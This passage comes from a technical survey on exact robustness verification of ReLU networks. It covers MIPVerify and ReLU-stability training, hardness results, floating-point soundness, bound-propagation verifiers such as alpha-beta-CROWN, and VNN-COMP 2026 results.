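The two small convolutional networks have the same design, but the adversarially trained one took 39 times as long to verify (the paper calls this two orders of magnitude). Across all eleven results, every network with fewer than 200 unstable ReLUs averaged under 8 seconds, and every one with between 298 and 576 averaged over 20 seconds. The residual network is an exception, with the most unstable ReLUs but a short time. The bounds ruled out about seven of its nine rival labels, which probably helped, whereas they ruled out none for the semidefinite network.

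Eleven results from networks that differ in many ways are not enough to separate the two effects, but both predict verification time better than the total number of ReLUs does, because they determine how much searching is left. On the small certified network at ε = 0.1, MIPVerify settled more than 95% of the images without splitting on any variable.

A network can also be easy to verify at one ε and hard at a slightly larger one. For this network, trained for ε = 0.1, the number of unstable units rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. The two MNIST networks trained by other methods showed no such jump.

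Tjeng and colleagues also sped up verification by removing small weights. Many weights in the semidefinite network were close to zero, so they set the smallest 80% in the first layer and 25% in the second to exactly zero, and scaled up the rest to compensate. The error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the upper bound on adversarial error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. The new bound applies only to the altered network. When they removed 90% of the first layer's weights, verification became faster still, but the adversarial error was then at least 17.97%.

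### Training with the verifier in mind

If training determines how hard a network is to verify, networks can be trained to be easy to verify. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) took this approach. Kai Xiao and Tjeng wrote this companion paper with Nur Muhammad Shafiullah and Aleksander Mądry, also at MIT, and presented it at the same 2019 conference.

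Xiao and colleagues started with adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The resulting network was 99.17% accurate but so hard to verify that MIPVerify, with an hour per image, proved only 19 of the first 100 test images robust. They then made the weights sparse in two steps. First, they used l1 regularisation, which adds the total size of the weights to the quantity that training minimises and so drives many of them towards zero. Then they set any weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. With only 120 seconds per image, MIPVerify could now prove 89.13% of the full test set robust, and the network's ordinary accuracy had fallen by 0.18 percentage points.

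The l1 step increased sparsity, but it also cut the average number of unstable ReLUs from 1,518 to 505, so part of its benefit came from stability. The second step is a cleaner test of sparsity because it left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged, at 503. It still nearly halved the search time.

Next they pruned ReLUs. If fewer than 10% of the training images switched a unit on, they replaced its output with zero, and if fewer than 10% switched it off, they let its input pass straight through. This raised the proved share to 91.58%. They used this network as the control when testing their main idea, a penalty on unstable ReLUs.

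For a unit whose input lies between l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l),

summed over all the ReLUs and multiplied by a chosen weight. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable, their product is positive and the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. If zero lies between them, the product is negative and the penalty rises towards 1. A unit with the range −0.5 to 3 has a penalty of 0.46, and one with the range 0.1 to 2 has a penalty of −0.83. The simpler choice would be a function that only records whether the signs agree, but such a function is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

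Training requires computing these bounds repeatedly, so Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic instead of linear programs. Interval arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide, so the penalty applies to every unstable unit but also to some stable ones. To narrow the ranges, they tracked how always-on units depend on earlier layers. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1 and feeds two units, x + 2 and 2 − x. Plain interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5. Both units are always on, so the x terms cancel and the sum is exactly 4.

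At ε = 0.1, the penalty cut the average number of unstable ReLUs from 278 to 101 and the mean search time from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds, and it raised the proved share to 94.33%. Across the three MNIST settings (ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), it made the search 4 to 13 times faster and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the search was 1.6 to 3.7 times faster.

These speed-ups leave out the time spent computing bounds before the search. With that time included, verification on MNIST became about 2.4 to 3 times faster. For a larger MNIST network trained in the same way, the search took only 0.27 seconds per image, while computing the bounds took 157 seconds.

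### What the penalty cost

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the penalty raised provable adversarial accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain in provable accuracy mainly to the verifier finishing more often within its 120-second limit. The network's true adversarial accuracy was between 7.09% and 31.28% without the penalty and between 20.27% and 22.74% with it, where the upper bounds come from PGD attacks. The penalty therefore gave a much more precise estimate of the network's robustness, but may have reduced that robustness.

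They also compared their networks with the best single networks from three groups that used certified training. Each cell gives provable adversarial accuracy, with ordinary accuracy in brackets:

| Setting | Xiao and colleagues | Wong and colleagues | Dvijotham and colleagues | Mirman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.33% (98.68%) | 96.33% (98.92%) | 95.56% (98.80%) | 96.60% (99.00%) |
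| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.68% (97.33%) | 56.90% (85.13%) | – | 82.00% (96.60%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.93% (61.12%) | 53.89% (68.28%) | – | 52.20% (62.00%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.27% (40.45%) | 21.78% (28.67%) | 26.67% (48.64%) | 35.20% (54.20%) |

Mirman and colleagues tested only 500 images. They also used slightly smaller limits on CIFAR-10, as did Dvijotham and colleagues in the last row. On MNIST at 0.3, the gap between 80.68% and 82.00% is within the sampling error of 500 images, so neither method is clearly better. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead of almost 15 points is too large to be sampling error, and the slightly smaller limit is unlikely to explain it. The table leaves out Wong and colleagues' cascades, in which later networks handle the images that earlier ones can't certify. These reached 63.59% at 2/255 and 29.05% at 8/255.

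Xiao and colleagues defend their approach less by these scores than by its "universality": it should work with many training procedures and many verifiers. Certified training ties the network to one verifier. They cite Raghunathan and colleagues, who found that their own verifier could prove less than 10% of inputs robust on a network trained by Wong and Kolter's method, and that the same was true of Wong and Kolter's verifier on a network trained by Raghunathan and colleagues' method. An exact verifier isn't tied to a particular training method.

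The reasoning holds for any verifier that splits unstable ReLUs, as recent ones still do in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026). Each unstable ReLU doubles the worst-case number of cases (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), so removing even a few can save a lot of work. But Xiao and colleagues tested only one combination, adversarial training with MIPVerify and Gurobi. According to their code's instructions, any verifier will work "in theory", but those two programs are required. They also found that some searches stayed slow despite few unstable ReLUs, for reasons they could not identify. The approach barely reduced ordinary accuracy on MNIST, but lowered it by ten points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where two of the three rivals had better ordinary and provable accuracy.

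## Where exact verification stops, and the verifiers that followed

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, and each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. But worst-case results can be misleading. The simplex method for linear programs takes exponential time on some contrived problems, yet a small random change to the numbers in such a problem makes the expected time polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A small random change might likewise make hard networks easier to verify.

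In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considered networks that an opponent chooses and random noise then alters, shifting every weight and constant independently. Soltanalian proved that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, which complexity theorists generally doubt. The result already holds for networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise of size 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

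The proof turns a logic formula into a network. The formula has m clauses, each true if at least one of its three conditions holds. The network uses four ReLUs per clause, and its highest possible output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from those where every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The highest outputs for these two kinds of formula differ by at least m/30, so a threshold halfway between them has a margin of m/60 on each side. The noise moves the output by an amount that grows with m, but it changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore quickly distinguish the two kinds of formula.

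The theorem concerns the worst network an opponent could choose. Soltanalian says that it doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and it doesn't rule out fast algorithms when few ReLUs are unstable. This is consistent with the 2019 timings, in which networks with few unstable ReLUs were quick to verify. Typical networks may well avoid the worst case, but random noise in their weights is not enough to guarantee it.

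The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network is written down. For example, a unit s that always lies between 1 and 3 can be rewritten as 2 + max(0, s − 2) − max(0, 2 − s), which introduces two unstable ReLUs. The tool Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify by destabilising their stable units without changing what the networks compute. Its developers contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

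### What one certificate covers

A robustness certificate from MIPVerify covers one image, one set of allowed changes and one piecewise-linear network. It gives no guarantee for images outside the test set, or for a rotated version of the image if the allowed changes include only small pixel changes.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that their encoding works for any set of altered images that is a union of polytopes (regions with flat faces), not just for an l∞ box. Linear inequalities describe each polytope, and 0-or-1 variables select the one that contains the altered image. A curved set has to be enclosed in a polytope first. A proof for the polytope also covers the curved set, but an adversarial example may lie in the polytope and outside the curved set, so the verifier no longer gives an exact answer for the curved set.

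The VNN-COMP benchmarks include several sets of this kind. For MetaRoom, a collection of indoor scenes, the researchers recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel during a tiny camera movement, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and used these ranges as the input box. In another benchmark, a second network generates sheared versions of a handwritten digit and passes them to the classifier. The verifier treats the two as one network and searches over the inputs that control the shear. The certificate depends on how well the generating network represents real shearing.

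Certificates can also cover more than the inputs near one example. In the Cersyve benchmark, verifiers check whether a safety condition for a controller holds at every state in a bounded region. But the benchmark's networks have only two to six inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST image.

The restriction to linear pieces is specific to the MILP encoding. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier in 2026, also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid by bounding the curve between straight lines and splitting its range where the bounds are too loose.

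### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

MIPVerify's proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers, but both the solver and the deployed network round their results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify and showed that rounding can make a complete verifier's robustness claims wrong.

One remedy for the solver's rounding is to have a separate program check its proof in exact fractions. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, sets out certificates for this purpose. Suppose one case in the search requires both x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, so the case is impossible, and the certificate is the pair of multipliers (1, 1). For a general system of constraints Av ≤ b, the certificate is a list of non-negative multipliers y with

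yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

A similar list of multipliers can prove that a bound follows from the constraints. The solver can still use rounded arithmetic to find them, because the checker will reject any that are wrong. Certificates can also be short, since proving that a case with d variables is impossible never takes more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers.

These certificates still describe the real-number network, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed network is a different mathematical object. A computer's result for a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and software. Verifying the network in full precision doesn't solve this unless the deployed network also runs in full precision.

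Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, accounts for the network's own rounding in a faster but incomplete verifier. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the true label's lead can change per unit of change in the input. The usual test certifies an image if the lead is greater than L·ε, where ε is here the maximum l2 distance from the image. Murray also bounds how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere within that distance, and requires the lead to exceed L·ε plus this bound. The check takes milliseconds per image and, except on CIFAR-10, lowers certified accuracy only slightly. But it leaves some robust images uncertified, so it doesn't solve the rounding problem for exact verification.

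How much rounding matters depends on the network. Murray tested three naturally trained networks at the usual perturbation limits, looking for test images whose real-number certificates were false, and found none. The rounding errors were tiny, and for most images the top class's score led by a comfortable margin. The danger is greater when the network comes from an untrusted source. An exact verifier also has less protection than Murray's verifier, because it certifies images right up to the limit and leaves no slack to absorb a rounding error.

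Adversarial examples have the same problem, since rounding can decide which of two nearly tied labels the network picks. In 2026, VNN-COMP's organisers began checking the inputs of claimed counterexamples with no tolerance and running each one through the same fixed software version. If the network's outputs miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the example can't be used to penalise another tool that claimed a proof.

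### Tighter relaxations

Much of the later work aims to get better bounds before splitting. Tjeng's encoding relaxes each ReLU using only the range of the sum going into it, but using the range of each input to that sum can give a tighter relaxation. For example, if a unit y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) has both inputs between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 2, and the triangle relaxation allows y to reach 1 when the sum is zero. The inequality y ≤ 1 + x₂ also holds for every allowed input, and at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 it forces y to its true value of 0.

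Ross Anderson, Joey Huchette and colleagues add inequalities of this kind in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2020). A unit can have one for every subset of its inputs, too many to write out, so the solver adds only those that its current fractional solution violates.

Relaxing units one at a time has a limit. Salman and colleagues (2019) brought most relaxation methods into one framework. According to Jia and Rinard's summary, they found an inherent barrier to tight verification for methods that relax the network layer by layer. In the three-unit network from the earlier worked example, the lead, 2(x + 1) − h₁ + h₂ − 2.95, is 0.05 everywhere, but the triangle relaxation can only show that it is at least −0.05. The relaxation treats h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x) separately, so it does not use the fact that h₁ − h₂ always equals 2x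 − 1. Adding that equation gives a lead of exactly 0.05, without splitting.

Finding joint constraints for every group of units takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, find them for only a few groups, which they choose with the rules that verifiers already use to decide which ReLU to split. They added this method to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. With it, Marabou solved 49% more queries on fully connected MNIST networks, in 17% less time.

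### Bound propagation on graphics processors

The biggest change since 2019 is that the leading verifiers mostly avoid linear programs. They use bound propagation, which puts one straight line above each unstable ReLU and another below it. Working backwards from the output, the verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a single linear function of the input, a·x + c, that never exceeds the true lead. Over an l∞ box around an image x̂, the minimum of that function is

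a·x̂ − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) + c.

This takes only matrix operations, so a graphics processor can compute bounds for many cases at once.

In the small network above, h₁ is subtracted, so it needs its upper line, x − 0.4. The other unstable unit, h₂, is added, so it needs a lower line. Any line α(1 − 2x) with α between 0 and 1 will do. The lead is then at least

(1 − 2α)x + α − 0.55.

With α at 0 or 1, the minimum is −0.15. With α at 0.5, it is −0.05, which is as good as the linear program's answer. α-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, finds good slopes by gradient ascent.

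β-CROWN adds branch and bound. If it splits on h₁, new choices of α give a lower bound of 0.05 on both sides, which completes the proof. In harder problems, the bound also has to use the condition that each split introduces. On the side where h₁ is off, 2x − 1 is at most zero. β-CROWN adds β(2x − 1) to the lower bound, with β at least zero. The extra term is never positive on that side, so the bound remains valid, and a good choice of β can raise its minimum over the whole box.

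*Clip-and-Verify*, a 2025 addition to this family, uses the same conditions to cut away parts of the input box and tighten the bounds on earlier layers. On one control benchmark, it reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. When Gurobi was used for the tightening step, each round took 2.47 seconds even with the solver stopped after ten iterations, compared with 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor for bounds of similar accuracy.

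### A direct comparison with MIPVerify

Faster bounds don't always lead to more proofs. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) ran MIPVerify and β-CROWN on six fully connected MNIST networks, using 100 correctly classified images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The mean times include images that timed out.

| Layers × units | Proved robust, MIPVerify | Proved robust, β-CROWN | Mean time, MIPVerify | Mean time, β-CROWN |
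|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 69 | 47 | 600 s | 1,047 s |
| 5 × 80 | 68 | 49 | 807 s | 1,046 s |
| 6 × 100 | 65 | 51 | 925 s | 990 s |
| 9 × 100 | 67 | 45 | 964 s | 1,111 s |
| 10 × 80 | 77 | 58 | 675 s | 845 s |
| 9 × 200 | 53 | 59 | 1,199 s | 830 s |

MIPVerify proved more images robust on five of the networks and was faster on the same five. β-CROWN did better on the widest.

This comparison probably understates β-CROWN. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival verifier and left β-CROWN on its default settings. β-CROWN reported no adversarial examples, even on the smallest network, where MIPVerify found 11. The two programs also ran on different machines, although β-CROWN's results were almost the same without a graphics processor. The test included no large convolutional networks, where bound propagation is most useful. The comparison does show that an integer program can still be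 competitive on small networks that need a lot of splitting.

### Where integer programs are still used

Xu and colleagues also found a way to use fewer 0-or-1 variables. They write a ReLU as (s + |s|)/2, where s is the sum going into it. If the solver is minimising an expression that contains +|s|, it can replace |s| with a variable t that satisfies t ≥ s and t ≥ −s. Minimising pushes t down to |s|, so no 0-or-1 variable is needed. With −|s|, the solver would push t upwards without limit, so the 0-or-1 variable is still needed.

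In the small network, h₂ has a positive weight in the lead and h₁ has a negative one, so only h₁ needs a 0-or-1 variable. The signs reverse when the verifier computes an upper bound instead of a lower one, so each unit in the last hidden layer needs the variable for only one of the two bounds. This halves the layer's total across both bounds. Xu and colleagues argue that earlier layers can't be reduced in this way, assuming P ≠ NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, avoids this limit by treating each earlier layer as the last one while computing that layer's bounds.

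On the six networks, LayerABS left 7 to 22 fewer images per hundred undecided than MIPVerify did. Most of the improvement seems to come from techniques other than its new encoding. LayerABS first tries a quick relaxation of the whole network, then uses 0-or-1 variables in only the last two layers, and encodes everything exactly only if both attempts fail. When Xu and colleagues put the standard encoding back into LayerABS, it decided at most two fewer images per network, and the new encoding reduced mean time by only 3% to 9%. Even those figures may overstate the new encoding's benefit, because the standard encoding they describe uses a single bound M for each ReLU, which Tjeng and colleagues had already shown to be much slower than using separate lower and upper bounds.

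Integer programming also helps the bound-propagation verifiers. α,β-CROWN switches to a mixed integer program for smaller networks, using bounds from α-CROWN. It can also use cutting planes, as MILP solvers do. On one CIFAR-10 network tested in *Clip-and-Verify*, cuts from a mixed integer program raised the share of images proved robust from 42.0% to 47.5%, and the average time from 4.0 to 10.5 seconds. The upper limit on that share, based on attacks, was 53.0%. BICCOS, a newer way of generating cuts, reached 48.0% in an average of 9.0 seconds.

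### The field in 2026

Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP in 2026, and MIPVerify was not one of them. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won both tracks. These are selected results from the regular track, which had 3,373 instances:

| Tool | Place | Instances solved | Share | Wrong or missing a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
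| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool that its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines bound propagation on graphics processors with several other methods, including MILP solving.

The 94% is high partly because many of the instances are easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, solved almost half of the instances with only a PGD attack followed by bound propagation without splitting. The researchers who propose each benchmark choose its instances and time limits, generally to fit the rules' six-hour cap on its total running time.

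Network size is an equally poor predictor of difficulty. The benchmark networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million in the image classifier VGGNet16. But the vision transformers, which use the design behind today's language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the best result that *Clip-and-Verify* reports on the 2024 version of their benchmark is 61% of cases verified. Attacks had found no counterexamples in the rest.

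Progress is clearer on networks trained to be verifiable. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best single network in Xiao and colleagues' 2018 comparison had a provable adversarial accuracy of 53.89% and an ordinary accuracy of 68.28%. One of the networks used for a new VNN-COMP benchmark has a provable accuracy of 66.04% and an ordinary accuracy of 83.54%. Better training and better verifiers both contributed, but these figures don't separate their effects.

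Verification time still limits what researchers can prove about such networks. A wider version of the same network correctly classifies 85.37% of unperturbed test images. α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 60.28% of the test images but could not decide another 14.33% within 1,000 seconds each, so the network's adversarial accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.
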